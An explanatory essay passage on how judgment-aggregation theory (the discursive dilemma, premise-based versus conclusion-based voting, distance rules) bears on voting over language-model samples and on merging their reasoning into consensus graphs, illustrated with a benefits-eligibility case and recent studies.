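The remaining option is to give up independence. List considers this the most compelling option for human groups and identifies strategic voting as its main drawback. A judge who dislikes the likely verdict can misreport a finding to change it. Dietrich and List prove that any rule immune to this must satisfy independence, provided it accepts all consistent inputs. Separately drawn samples have no access to each other's votes, and there is no evident reason for them to produce strategic misreports, so the drawback seems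 much smaller here. In an explanation, independence protects the link between a reported finding and the votes on that finding.

One simple method is to vote on complete sets of judgments. The program treats "resident, income too high, No" as one package and returns the most common one. The reasons in the winning package always imply its answer, and they all appear together in at least one sample. The vote can tie, as in the benefits case, where three packages get three votes each. The method can also overrule the majority answer. If both conditions are met in four samples, only the residence condition in three and only the income condition in two, the most common package is the one for Yes, although No has five of the nine votes.

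Another method takes the propositions in a fixed order. The program follows the majority on each one unless its earlier verdicts have already settled the matter. List calls this a sequential priority rule. Premise-based voting is the version that puts the premises first. With the original nine samples, the order determines both the answer and the reasons:

| Order | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Residence, income, answer | Resident, income low enough, Yes |
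| Residence, answer, income | Resident, No, so the income is too high |
| Income, answer, residence | Income low enough, No, so not resident |

Two of these orders produce opposite grounds for refusal from the same votes, so whoever sets the order determines the ground, even if the program reports every vote accurately.

Dietrich (2006), in *Judgment aggregation*, found a similar sensitivity even in rules that use plain majority voting. A designer can change a verdict by changing which propositions the group votes on and deducing the rest. If the agency polls its samples only on residence and the answer, the majorities imply that the income is too high, but if it polls them only on income and the answer, the majorities imply that the claimant is not resident. Dietrich proved that if a rule always returns complete and consistent judgments, and no change of this kind can alter its verdicts,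 then it either ignores the votes or is a dictatorship.

Distance-based rules avoid choosing an order. Pigozzi (2006), in *Belief Merging and the Discursive Dilemma*, brought them into judgment aggregation from a branch of computer science that merges conflicting bodies of information. The rule considers only consistent verdicts and picks the one that is closest to the samples overall. A common measure of the distance between two sets of judgments is the number of propositions on which they differ. If $v$ is a possible verdict and $v_i$ is the set of judgments in sample $i$, the rule minimises

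$$D(v)=\sum_{i=1}^{9} d(v,v_i)$$

The benefits rule allows four consistent verdicts. The middle columns of the table give each verdict's distance from one sample in each group.

| Possible verdict | Samples 1–3 | Samples 4–6 | Samples 7–9 | Total for all nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resident, income low enough, Yes | 0 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| Resident, income too high, No | 2 | 0 | 2 | 12 |
| Not resident, income low enough, No | 2 | 2 | 0 | 12 |
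| Not resident, income too high, No | 3 | 1 | 1 | 15 |

Three verdicts tie at 12, so the tie-break decides whether the claimant gets the benefit and, if not, why. Double-counting disagreements about the final answer would take the Yes verdict out of the tie, but the two contradictory refusals would still be tied.

A different measure of distance wouldn't help, because the tie comes from the symmetry of the votes. Swapping "residence" and "income" throughout the nine samples gives the same nine samples in another order. A rule that treats samples equally and the two conditions alike must give both conditions the same verdict. It can return Yes against six votes, or a No that rejects both conditions, which no sample did. To reject only the income condition, a rule would have to favour one condition over the other or choose at random.

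Even without a tie, a distance-based rule is awkward because it can overturn a majority to remove a contradiction. Suppose sample 7 now accepts residence and rejects low income, as samples 4 to 6 do. Residence has seven supporters, low income has five and No has six. These majorities still conflict, and the closest consistent verdict is "resident, income too high, No", with a total distance of 10. The rule overturns the majority for low income, the narrowest of the three, because this removes the contradiction with the smallest total distance.

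The claimant would read that their income is too high, although five of the nine samples found that it wasn't. The program chose this reason partly because it fits the answer. A faithful explanation would have to mention those five votes and the calculation that overrode them.

### What the theorems rule out

An agency might want three things from every vote: the answer that most samples gave, the finding on each premise that most samples gave, and findings that imply the answer. In the benefits case it can have any two of these, but not all three. It can report the majority answer with the majority findings, which contradict it. It can keep the majority findings and report the Yes they imply, although most samples answered No. Or it can keep the majority answer and support it with a finding that contradicts most samples.

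The benefits case alone shows that no rule can guarantee all three for every set of samples. List and Pettit's theorem shows that replacing "most" with another test doesn't help, as long as the same test applies to every proposition and the system must take a position on all of them. The later theorems also exclude many of the less uniform rules.

This limits what a voting rule can guarantee, but in many sets of samples, including the aligned ones, the majority findings do imply the majority answer. A program can recognise these sets by counting. The agency could offer the majority findings as reasons when they imply the answer and report a conflict when they don't. How often it would have to report a conflict depends on its model and its files.

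The theorems also concern only the judgments that a system reports as its own, so they don't imply that a voted answer has no causes. In the benefits case, the agency could write that six samples answered No, three because they found the income too high and three because they found that the claimant was not a resident. The impossibility theorems don't rule out this explanation, because it doesn't attribute a single ground to the system. It is faithful if those findings led to the six votes. Whether they did depends on how the model works, so no voting rule can establish it.

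## Should the system vote on the answer or on the steps?

When the samples' findings conflict with their answers, the agency has to decide which to count. Conclusion-based voting counts only the final answers, as self-consistency does. Premise-based voting counts the findings on each premise, then applies the eligibility rule to the majority findings. In the benefits case, the two procedures produce opposite decisions from the same nine samples.

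| | Conclusion-based voting | Premise-based voting |
|---|---|---|
| What the program counts | Final answers | Findings on residence and on income |
| Result of the count | No, 6–3 | Resident, 6–3; income low enough, 6–3 |
| Answer | No | Yes |
| Reasons the system adopts | None | Resident, and income below the limit |
| Samples that gave this answer | 6 | 3 |

So whether this claimant gets the money depends on which voting procedure the agency chose before anyone opened the file. In *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason*, List finds that with two premises and a large group, the procedures disagree in one case in eight if every set of probabilities for the voters' possible views is equally likely. That is a theoretical baseline, and the rate for a given model and set of files could be well above or below it.

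### What premise-based voting explains

Suppose the agency writes, "The system found that you are resident and that your income is below the limit, so you qualify." This letter is faithful to what the program did, because the program adopted those two findings and derived the answer from them.

Changing the votes confirms that the answer depends on the findings and not on the samples' final answers. If two of the six samples that accepted the income had rejected it, the income finding would have failed by 5 to 4 and the answer would have been No. If all nine samples had reversed their final answers but the findings had stayed the same, the answer would still be Yes. We can establish this without looking inside the model because a line of ordinary code links the findings to the answer.

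However, the explanation is faithful only to the samples as a group. If the claimant asks why the system found them resident, the agency can reply only that six of nine samples did. That count has the same gaps as the count of final answers.

Still, counting the votes on each finding is more useful, because it shows which condition failed and by how much. A claimant who lost on income by 5 to 4 knows to send payslips, and the agency can then repeat the vote on income alone.

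The drawback is that the system returns an answer that six of the nine samples did not give. In the earlier case with an application deadline, no sample would have given the returned answer. Whether this matters depends partly on which procedure is right more often.

### Which procedure is right more often?

Bovens and Rabinowicz, in *Democracy and Argument*, compared the two procedures with a model based on Condorcet's jury theorem. Their example is a university department voting on tenure, which a candidate deserves only if both their teaching and research are good enough. Each voter judges each of these two premises correctly with probability $p$, independently of the other premise and the other voters.

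Let $M$ be the probability that the majority is right about one premise. For nine samples and $p=0.6$, the sum used earlier for reruns of the same file gives an $M$ of about 0.73. If the claimant meets both conditions, premise-based voting gets the answer right only when both majorities are right, which has a probability of $M^2$, or 54%. Under conclusion-based voting, a sample answers Yes only if it is right about both conditions, which happens 36% of the time. The probability that at least five of the nine samples answer Yes is 19%.

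If the claimant meets only one condition, the correct answer is No, and conclusion-based voting does better. Premise-based voting goes wrong when the majority is right about the condition that is met and wrong about the other, which happens about 20% of the time. Conclusion-based voting goes wrong only when at least five of the nine samples each make that same pair of judgments. A single sample does so 24% of the time, but five or more do so only 4% of the time.

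| The claimant meets | Premise-based voting is right | Conclusion-based voting is right |
|---|---|---|
| Both conditions | 54% | 19% |
| One condition | 80% | 96% |
| Neither condition | 93% | 99% |

The average accuracy depends on how many claimants qualify. The next table assumes that the two conditions are independent and equally likely to hold. The last column shows how often the agency would be right if it refused everyone.

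| Chance that each condition holds | Claimants who qualify | Premise-based | Conclusion-based | Refusing everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 9% | 84% | 91% | 91% |
| 50% | 25% | 77% | 77% | 75% |
| 70% | 49% | 69% | 58% | 51% |

In the top row, conclusion-based voting scores clearly higher than premise-based voting, but no higher than refusing everyone would. List warns against relying on a single accuracy figure for this reason. A medical test that always comes back negative is nearly always right about a rare disease but never detects it. With samples like these, conclusion-based voting similarly rejects nearly everyone, and more sampling makes it worse. With 101 samples, a claimant who meets both conditions has about a 96% chance of a Yes under premise-based voting and well under 1% under conclusion-based voting.

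With a better model, whose findings are each right 90% of the time instead of 60%, the choice hardly matters for a claimant who meets both conditions. With nine samples, that claimant gets a Yes 99.8% of the time under premise-based voting and 98.4% under conclusion-based voting. But under the earlier rule with ten conditions, a claimant who meets them all gets a Yes about 99% of the time under premise-based voting and only 17% under conclusion-based voting.

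These figures are based on the assumptions that a sample's errors on different premises are independent and that the model is more often right than wrong about each condition in the file at hand. The strong dependence that List warned about would make the two procedures disagree less often. If the model misreads the lease in most samples, premise-based voting will reliably adopt the misreading.

### Right for the right reasons

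In the one-condition case, some correct refusals are correct by accident. Suppose a claimant has a low income but lives abroad. If the system finds that they live in the country and earn too much, it reaches the right answer through two mistakes. If the claimant then proves that their income is low, the agency has no stated reason left for refusing them, even though the refusal was correct.

Bovens and Rabinowicz therefore also measure how often each procedure is right for the right reasons, meaning without a mistake about either condition. In premise-based voting, this requires a majority to be right about each condition. In conclusion-based voting, it requires a majority of voters who are each right about both. With nine samples and $p=0.6$, this happens 54% of the time under premise-based voting and 19% under conclusion-based voting, whichever conditions the claimant meets.

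When the claimant meets only one of the two conditions, conclusion-based voting gives the right answer 96% of the time, but a majority of samples has both findings right only 19% of the time. Premise-based voting gives the right answer 80% of the time and has both findings right 54% of the time.

Premise-based voting can never do worse on this measure. If the same majority is right about both premises, then a majority is right about each one. The reverse doesn't hold, because the two majorities may consist of different voters.

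An agency that must give reasons should care about this measure more than about plain accuracy. Bovens and Rabinowicz note that not everyone would. Someone who counts any true belief from a reliable method as knowledge could prefer conclusion-based voting wherever it is right more often.

### When the answer is easier than the reasons

So far, each sample's answer has followed from separate findings, each more likely right than wrong. But people can sometimes judge the whole more reliably than its parts. In List's example, a space agency's experts must decide whether a shuttle is safe, which requires all its components to work. An expert may often sense that something is wrong without knowing which component is at fault.

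Suppose one of the shuttle's three components is faulty. Each of nine experts has a 0.6 probability of noticing a fault, but only a 0.3 probability of blaming the faulty component and a 0.15 probability of blaming each of the other two. If the experts vote on whether the shuttle is safe, the majority warns of a fault about 73% of the time. If they vote on each component, a majority blames the same component only about 11% of the time, and otherwise the panel declares the shuttle safe.

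A language model reading a benefits file could be in the same position. It might detect that the documents don't fit together without settling on which one is wrong. Some samples would then reject residence and others would reject the income, as in the nine samples of the benefits case. But scattered mistakes about a claimant who qualifies could produce the same pattern. The agency should follow the vote on the answers if the model has detected a real problem, and the vote on the premises if it is making scattered mistakes. It could find out which is more common by testing both procedures on old files with settled outcomes.

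The choice also depends on which kind of mistake is worse. Where all conditions must hold, premise-based voting accepts a claim whenever conclusion-based voting does, and sometimes when it doesn't, so it refuses fewer people who qualify and pays more people who don't. An agency that thinks refusing someone who qualifies is worse than paying someone who doesn't has a reason to prefer premise-based voting, even if the two methods are equally accurate.

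### Should a group have reasons of its own?

Political philosophers considered whether to vote on the answer or on the steps before the question arose for language models. Pettit frames the choice as whether only each member's judgments must be consistent, or the group's judgments as well.

Pettit argues from republican theory that the group should be consistent where possible. The theory holds that people are free only if nobody, including the state, can interfere arbitrarily in their lives. As Dietrich (2012) explains in *Judgment Aggregation and the Discursive Dilemma*, citizens must be able to contest what the state does to keep it from acting arbitrarily, and for that the state must act on reasons and publish them. Premise-based voting supplies such reasons, while conclusion-based voting leaves the voters' reasons unstated.

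Pettit allows that a group may instead keep its conclusion and revise a premise. In the benefits case, that brings back the two opposite grounds for refusal, even though six samples rejected each one.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein is the best-known source for the opposite view. In what Sunstein calls "incompletely theorized agreements", people agree on an outcome but not on the reasons for it. List notes that Sunstein meant them for judicial decisions and defends more public reasoning in politics. List extends the idea to all collective decisions and calls the result the minimal liberal account, in which a group decides only what to do and its members keep their reasons to themselves.

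In List's example, the members of a legislature all want to protect a natural habitat, some for its beauty, some for its religious significance and some for the tourists it attracts. No reason has majority support. If the legislature announced that it was protecting God's creation, it would offend atheists who support the policy. Requiring a shared reason could block a decision that everyone wants.

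This account is weak when the decision goes against someone. List describes a court where three judges each think the defendant committed a different one of three crimes. All three would send the defendant to prison, and the votes have the same pattern as in the habitat case. List argues that the court should vote on each crime separately, which means an acquittal. The court owes the defendant a legal justification, and it should take most care to avoid a wrongful conviction.

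In a third case with the same votes, the judges agree that a trial was flawed but disagree about how. List would let the majority for a retrial stand, because refusing one could leave an innocent person in prison. So in List's view the right procedure depends not only on the pattern of votes but also on what the decision is for and who suffers if it is wrong.

A refusal of benefits is closest to the prison case, because the agency is acting against someone who is entitled to a legal ground for the decision. A refusal supported by different grounds in different samples does not give them one. This is a reason for premise-based voting, at least when conclusion-based voting would produce a refusal.

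Some of the arguments on both sides lose their force when the voters are samples. The main objection to Pettit is that the group may override most of its members. Employees who vote down a pay sacrifice have a complaint if the chair announces that they accepted it, but the six No samples have none, because nobody owes a sample a say in the decision. Their answers matter only as evidence of whether the claimant qualifies. Announcing a reason also cannot offend or divide samples. The claimant is the one with a stake in the reasons, and Pettit's argument about contesting decisions applies directly to them.

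*Collectivizing Public Reason* gives another argument for collective reasons, but it doesn't apply to separately drawn samples. Moen, the author, considers letting a group vote only on its decision and then report the various reasons of the members in the majority. Moen prefers to require a collective reason, because members who have to find one together will share what they know and reach decisions that more people can accept. Separately drawn samples don't exchange information, so the requirement can't improve their reasoning in this way. The simpler option of reporting the majority's various reasons therefore loses less for samples than it would for a human group.

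### Voting with an eye on the result

Premise-based voting among people is also open to the strategic voting mentioned earlier. Suppose one member of a tenure committee thinks the candidate is good at both teaching and research, another thinks only the teaching is good, and the third thinks only the research is good. Premise-based voting grants tenure, because teaching and research each pass by 2 to 1. The second member, who thinks the candidate doesn't deserve tenure, can prevent this by pretending to find the teaching poor as well, so that it fails by 2 to 1.

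Conclusion-based voting gives nobody a reason to lie, since a member who wants a No can do no better than vote No. List reports a proof, from earlier work with Dietrich, about premise-based voting when all members care most about the final outcome. Each member then has an incentive to accept every premise if they want a Yes and to reject every premise if they want a No. If they all do so, premise-based voting always gives the same answer as conclusion-based voting, and the published reasons do not reflect what the members really think of the premises.

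Ordinary samples are generated without access to each other's votes and have no evident reason to misreport. Their prompts usually don't mention a vote, and a sample gains nothing if the system returns its answer. An instruction or training that rewarded a particular verdict could change this, but that would be a larger problem for the agency than its choice of voting procedure.

Yet a sample can produce the same pattern of votes without any motive. If the model leans towards No early in its reasoning and then writes findings to fit, it may reject conditions it would have accepted if asked about them alone. In the extreme case, every sample that leans towards No rejects both conditions. Premise-based voting then gives the same answer as conclusion-based voting, and the findings don't explain that answer.

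The agency can guard against this by asking about each condition in a separate run, without mentioning the claim. A model asked only "Is this person resident?" should be less likely to skew its finding towards a refusal. Separate runs also make it more plausible that errors on different conditions are independent, which is an assumption behind the accuracy figures.

Premise-based voting may also block some improper influences. Bovens and Rabinowicz ask, without answering, whether it does better when voters cannot be trusted to stick to the official criteria. Suppose a caseworker's hint of dishonesty leads some samples to find both conditions met but still answer No. Premise-based voting ignores those answers and uses only the two findings. But if the hint leads samples to discount the lease, it affects their finding on residence, and premise-based voting carries that effect into the final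 answer.

### Who writes the list?

Premise-based voting needs a list of premises that every sample affirms or denies. In the benefits case, the law supplies that list. Free-form samples usually don't share one, because they may use different steps or stop at the first failed condition. A program can try to match up the steps afterward, but the program then determines which premises are voted on.

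The list can determine the answer. Bovens and Rabinowicz show this with a proposition of the form

$$(A \vee B) \wedge (C \vee D)$$

which is true if at least one of $A$ and $B$ holds and at least one of $C$ and $D$ holds. A group may have majorities against each of $A$, $B$, $C$ and $D$, together with majorities for "$A$ or $B$" and for "$C$ or $D$". If it votes on the four small propositions, it rejects the whole. If it votes on the two larger ones, it accepts it.

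The same can happen to the claimant. Suppose the law counts a person as resident if they spent at least half the year in the country *or* have their main home there. The findings on residence and income in the nine samples are the same as before, but each sample now also includes the reasoning behind its finding on residence.

| Samples | Half the year in the country? | Main home there? | Resident? | Income below the limit? |
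|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 4, 5, 6 | no | yes | yes | no |
| 7, 8, 9 | no | no | no | yes |
| Majority | no, 6–3 | no, 6–3 | yes, 6–3 | yes, 6–3 |

If the list contains "resident" and "income below the limit", premise-based voting returns Yes. If the agency replaces "resident" with the two tests that define it, each test fails by 6 votes to 3, so the system finds that the claimant is not resident and returns No. The reasoning in the samples is the same in both cases, and both lists follow the law correctly.

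Conclusion-based voting is the limiting case, where the list contains only the final question. It doesn't have this instability because there is nothing to divide, but choosing it still means choosing a list.

An agency under pressure to save money could exploit this without changing the model. Splitting an "either-or" condition into its parts makes it harder to pass, because a part then counts only if it wins its own majority. Merging several conditions that must all hold into one question has the same effect, because a single majority must then accept all of them. The agency would still report every vote accurately. A claimant could detect the manipulation only by comparing the list with other lists the agency might have used.

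The best protection is to fix and publish the list before running the system on any live file. The statute's conditions are a natural starting point, but they don't settle how finely to divide each one, as the residence example shows. The agency could also test a few reasonable lists on each file and send the file to a human official if the lists lead to different answers.

### A million votes in a row

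Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used step-by-step voting to have a language model solve the Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes $2^{20}-1$ moves, or 1,048,575, and one wrong move would have made the run fail.

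The system, called MAKER, treated each move as a separate question. A fresh run of the model received the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and had to give the next move and the resulting position. The program drew samples until one reply was three votes ahead of every other, then passed the winning position to the next question. It discarded replies that were too long or in the wrong format, because these were more often wrong.

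If the right reply has probability $p$ and a single wrong reply gets all the rest, the chance that the right one is first to lead by $k$ votes is

$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

A model that makes one mistake in a thousand moves would make about a thousand mistakes over the whole puzzle. If a move must lead by three votes to be chosen, the formula gives a chance of about one in a billion that a move is wrong, so the chance of finishing without a mistake is about 99.9%. Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without a reasoning mode, and it completed the puzzle without an error.

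Voting on whole solutions would not have worked. Two samples that each attempt a million moves would almost never match exactly, and neither would likely be right. The computation needed to reach a given reliability grows exponentially with the number of moves the system requests per question.

The record of such a run is an unusually complete explanation of the final position. It lists every move that led there. The model proposed each move from the position that had won the previous vote, and each move then won its own vote. Anyone can replay the list and check that every move is legal. The record doesn't show why the model proposed a given move, but that hardly matters when moves are this easy to check.

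This was possible partly because the strategy in the prompt left only one correct move at each step, so there was no dispute over the list of steps. Moves and positions are also short enough for a program to compare character by character, and the model was right on nearly every move. Meyerson and colleagues state the general condition that, at each step, the model must be likely to produce a correct reply, and no wrong reply can be more likely. Even on this task, a few positions caused far more errors than the rest for no apparent reason, and one step needed 18 rounds of voting.

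Meyerson and colleagues distinguish execution (following a plan) from insight (finding one). MAKER tested only execution. The benefits case is partly similar to MAKER's task, since the law provides the conditions and the program can easily compare yes-or-no findings. But nobody has shown that the model is usually right about residence when the file is ambiguous. A legal memo or an original proof doesn't even have a fixed list of conditions to check.

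In early experiments, Meyerson and colleagues had the model write the list too. Some runs proposed ways to divide a task into two simpler ones, and other runs voted on which proposal to use. Meyerson and colleagues report promising results on multiplying large numbers. Every valid way of dividing up a multiplication leads to the same product, so the vote on the list can't change the correct answer. This isn't true of questions like the claimant's residence, where two valid lists produced opposite answers from the same nine samples.

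## What do systems that merge the reasoning of many samples deliver?

Premise-based voting needs a fixed list of steps, which free-form samples rarely share, so some systems build a list from the samples. A program splits each sample's reasoning into steps, groups the steps that make the same claim, and counts how many samples contain each claim. An agency could then send the claimant the merged reasons, with the number of samples that contain each one.

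Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues (2023), in *Answering Questions by Meta-Reasoning over Multiple Chains of Thought*, objected that voting leaves no single chain of reasoning that could serve as the explanation. They drew five chains for each question and gave the intermediate questions and answers from all five to a second model, which wrote its own explanation and answer. When the question was whether the film director Brad Peyton needed to know about seismology, the majority vote was No. The second model correctly answered Yes by combining facts from three chains (seismology is the study of earthquakes, *San Andreas* is a film, Peyton is a director). The definition of seismology came from a chain that had answered No.

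This method beat voting over the same chains on all seven question sets, by up to 5.7 percentage points. The largest gain was on HotpotQA, but most of it did not come from merging. Voting scored 51.3% there, while the second model scored 56.4% after reading only one chain and 57.0% after reading all five.

Belief-graph systems from around the same time used a model's yes-or-no answers about many connected statements instead of its reasoning chains. A solver then removed the contradictions among those answers with the smallest total penalty. Distance-based rules resolve contradictions among votes in much the same way.

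### From twelve texts to one graph

*Reasoning Consensus* (Parulekar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that merges samples into a consensus graph, a diagram that joins equivalent steps and records how many samples stated each. In the main tests, four small open models from different developers each answered every question three times, giving twelve samples per question. The paper also tests twelve samples from a single model, which is closer to self-consistency.

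A larger model, Qwen3.8-27B, turns each sample into a small graph. It labels every step as a plan, a fact, an inference or a conclusion, and links each step to the ones it depends on. The steps that jointly support another step are its premise set.

The program then uses a numerical measure of similarity in meaning to group steps across samples, and the larger model splits any group whose members make different claims. The model is instructed to treat a claim and its negation as different, so opposite findings on residence should end up in separate groups. In one run, the system's accuracy fell from 69.9% to 67.5% without this check.

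Each merged step $c$ now gets a weight. Its attestation $\alpha(c)$ is the share of samples that state it. A fact that rests on nothing else has a weight equal to its attestation. For any other step, the weight is

$$W(c) = \alpha(c)\,\max_{P}\left(\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P} W(p)\right)$$

where $P$ runs over the premise sets that samples gave for $c$. The program averages the weights within each premise set, keeps the highest average and multiplies it by the attestation. In Parulekar and colleagues' example, 8 of 12 samples state a step, and its two premise sets have strengths of 0.5 and 0.3. The step's weight is $\frac{8}{12} \times 0.5 \approx 0.33$. The weaker premise set makes no difference.

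The final answers are also steps in the graph, and an answer's attestation is its vote share. The system returns the answer with the largest weight, which is its vote share multiplied by the strength of the reasoning behind it. A minority answer can therefore win if its reasoning is strong enough. In a 7 to 5 vote, its reasoning would have to be more than 1.4 times as strong as the majority answer's.

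To show the reasons, the program works backwards from the winning answer, taking the strongest premise set at each step until it reaches facts. The result is the consensus line. The program can trace the best line for each losing answer in the same way.

### The benefits case as a graph

Suppose the program processes the nine samples from the benefits case correctly. To keep the arithmetic short, we treat each finding as a fact and assume that each No is based only on the failed condition. We inferred this application from the formula.

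| | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest premise set | Resident, income low enough | Not resident, *or* income too high |
| Strength of that premise set | 6/9 | 3/9 |
| Samples stating the conclusion | 3/9 | 6/9 |
| Weight of the conclusion | 2/9 | 2/9 |
| Vote share of the answer | 3/9 | 6/9 |
| Weight of the answer | 0.07 | 0.15 |

The two conclusions have equal weight because the findings for Yes are better supported, but more samples concluded No. The program breaks this tie by vote share, which favors No. No has two equally strong sets of premises, so the program needs another tie-break to choose between "not resident" and "income too high". Whichever it chooses, the claimant reads a reason that only three of the nine samples gave.

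In judgment aggregation terms, this design gives up independence. The program looks for the best support for the winning answer, so "Income too high" can appear among the system's reasons even though it lost the vote on income by 6 to 3. The design also takes no position on steps outside the line, so its judgments are incomplete. In return, the claimant sees the vote counts. If the agency also sends the best line for Yes, the claimant can see that six samples accepted each of the two conditions, which is useful in an appeal.

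### A small gain, mostly on ties

Parulekar and colleagues tested the system three times on 1,619 questions about law, science, medicine, stories and logic. It was right 69.4% of the time, compared with 69.0% for a majority vote over the same twelve samples. Two methods in which models read each other's answers scored 69.5% and 70.3%.

*When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) recommends examining such figures more closely, because a method can correct some voted answers while spoiling others. It calls these changes rescues and regressions. The consensus graph produced 110 rescues and 91 regressions in 4,857 cases. On expert questions in law, science and medicine, it produced 58 rescues and 33 regressions. On questions about stories, it produced 45 of each, and on formal logic it did slightly worse than voting.

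The vote was tied in 5.3% of cases. In those cases, using the graph gave the right answer 49.4% of the time, against 40.9% for a random choice, though the uncertainty range for this gain runs from almost zero to 17 points. A calculation from the published breakdown suggests that ties account for nearly all of the overall improvement. An agency that draws nine samples on a yes-or-no question never has a tie, so the graph would probably add little accuracy.

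Althoubi similarly found that votes weighted by signs of confidence gave the same answer as a plain vote in 98.5% of cases and were right in 56.3% of the rest.

When the graph changes an answer, it tends to favour the answer whose samples share more steps with each other. The samples with the right answer shared more steps than those with the leading wrong answer in the rescues, and fewer in the regressions. This tendency helps where correct samples cite the same statute or medical fact, but does little where there are many good routes to an answer.

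The graph uses many more tokens than the vote for such a small gain, about 65,100 per question compared with 15,800. Half of the graph's tokens go to turning samples into graphs. The explanation it provides is a better reason to use it than the gain.

### When does the graph explain the answer?

A plain vote ignores the reasoning. If the graph's weights select the answer, changing the reasoning could change the result, because the weights depend on which steps the samples share. The consensus line is then part of the calculation. Since the formula uses only the strongest premise set at each step, the line contains every step that contributed to the winning answer's weight, and a reader with the counts could recalculate that weight. A complete account would also include the runner-up's best line, because the winner was chosen by comparing the two answers' weights.

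That makes the graph a faithful explanation of how the program chose between the answers, but like the vote count, it doesn't explain why a model wrote any particular step.

Even so, the graph rarely has much influence. In 24% of cases, all twelve samples gave the same answer, so the weights could not affect the result. In another 40%, the leading answer was ahead by at least half the votes, and the graph almost never overturned it. In those cases the consensus line describes a real calculation, but a plain vote would nearly always have given the same answer.

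A faithful explanation of an answer may have to include causes that give no reason to think the answer true. On one logic question, seven samples answered "uncertain" and five answered "true". The wording of the "uncertain" conclusions differed so much that the program matched only three of the seven with each other, but it matched four of the five "true" ones. Parulekar and colleagues report that the lines for the two answers were otherwise equally strong. The system wrongly returned "true" because the program failed to match more of the "uncertain" conclusions.

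If an agency instead takes a majority vote and adds a graph afterwards, changing every weight in the graph would not change the answer. The graph may still accurately summarize what the samples wrote, but it does not describe how the system chose the answer.

Parulekar and colleagues used the graph in this second way in their study with human readers. Eighteen graduate students each looked at six questions, two presented as a graph, two as a debate transcript, and two as the twelve full samples with a vote tally. All three formats gave the same overall answer, and the graph paired the majority answer's line with the best line for the minority answer. The students had to identify the main point that most samples relied on and where the samples diverged.

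| | Graph | Samples and tally | Debate transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct responses | 82% | 82% | 79% |
| Median time per question | 3.4 minutes | 5.1 minutes | 4.4 minutes |
| Median effort, from 1 to 5 | 2.5 | 4 | 3 |

Students were faster but no more accurate with the graph, and the time difference between the graph and the twelve samples fell just short of statistical significance ($p = 0.06$). Fourteen of the eighteen students preferred the graph for future use. Half the questions had a wrong majority answer, but the students were not asked to judge whether the answer was right. The study therefore suggests that a graph saves effort, but leaves open whether it would help a claimant or an official catch a mistake.

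In a second test, a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, compared the consensus line with a random line through the same graph to the same answer. Controlling for length, it preferred the consensus line with a probability of 0.61. It judged whether the steps fitted the problem, followed from each other and left no gaps. These are qualities of a good justification, but a line could have all of them without having affected the answer.

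### Reasons that no single sample gave

A program that joins steps from different samples can produce an argument that appears in none of them. One of Parulekar and colleagues' puzzles is about how to assign Naomi, Emily and Oliver to two tasks. Five samples chose option A, five chose B and two chose C. The system returned B, which was correct. Its argument combines steps from samples from all four models, and no single sample contains every step. The step about Emily and Oliver's complementary strengths appears in seven samples, two of which chose A.

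The argument can still be sound, just as facts from several witnesses can add up to a case that no witness could have made alone. But a program assembled it from steps that a certain number of samples stated, so it isn't a record of how any sample reached B.

"Said by 7 of 12" counts samples on both sides of the vote, so it does not mean that seven samples used the step as a reason for B. An agency could print two counts beside each step, one for all samples and one for those that gave the winning answer. The second count would also show how widely the winning samples shared a reason, which is the hardest part of an honest label to produce by hand.

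Steps from different samples may also contradict each other. On one medical question, the system's answer was correct, but a step found in six samples gave the patient's defect as an omphalocele, while the conclusion gave it as gastroschisis, a different condition. The formula does not lower the weight of a step that contradicts another, so the design gives up independence without guaranteeing consistency.

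Parulekar and colleagues also measured how much different routes to an answer overlap, dividing the number of merged steps that two routes share by the number that appear in either. The median overlap between the consensus line and a random alternative line to the same answer was 29%. For pairs of samples that both reached the right answer, the average overlap was 36.9% if they came from the same model and 28.5% if from different models.

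Lines of reasoning can share few steps without disagreeing. On one physics question, four samples calculated a probability one way and four another, and both groups got 1/3. A reader can check the answer by either method. The program may also miss matches between differently worded steps, which would make the overlap look lower than it is. Still, if two lines of reasoning for the same answer typically share less than a third of their steps, an agency that calls one of them "the reasoning" is choosing one of several.

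In *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient*, Wawer and Chudziak (2026) measured agreement on answers separately from similarity of reasoning. Five agents running on one model decided whether to keep or remove each of 600 social media comments from a hate speech collection. The agents largely agreed on the decision in 142 cases, and in 118 of those their reasoning fell below the researchers' threshold for similarity. The agents were told to take different perspectives, such as free expression or harm, so separate samples with one shared prompt would probably reason more alike. When agents agree for different reasons, Wawer and Chudziak recommend accepting the decision but keeping the different explanations instead of merging them. That advice fits a refusal of benefits that rests on two different grounds.

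### Errors in the counts

A merged explanation depends on the model that extracts the steps. The prompt that Parulekar and colleagues used gives this model the sample's final answer and requires every other step to support it, directly or through further steps. That leaves little room for false starts or abandoned doubts, so the graph can make a sample's reasoning look more orderly than it was. In about 4% of samples, the model left a step without support, and the program attached that step to the nearest earlier fact. These links are guesses, but they count the same as the others in the calculation.

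The eighteen students also checked a small selection of extracted steps against the original text and judged 64% fully grounded in it, 32% partly grounded and 3% unsupported. They agreed with 83% of the program's merges. If the other 17% join different claims, a step marked "8 of 12" may count samples that don't contain it. When the researchers used a smaller model to extract and match the steps, accuracy fell to 68.3%, slightly below the majority vote in the same run. An agency would need to report which model built the graph, because a different model could change the counts and sometimes the answer.

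Even a perfect extractor would not fix errors that the samples share. If most samples misread the same line of a payslip, the misreading gets a high weight. Parulekar and colleagues say that support in the graph corroborates a claim but does not verify it.

The graph makes some mistakes easier to find. One tax law question asked whether Alice was related to Bob under a rule about the children of a taxpayer's brother or sister. Eight samples answered no because they treated Alice as the taxpayer. The other four correctly treated Bob as the taxpayer and Alice as his brother's daughter. The vote and the graph both returned the wrong answer, but in the graph the two lines of reasoning diverge at a single step, which a reader could check against the statute.

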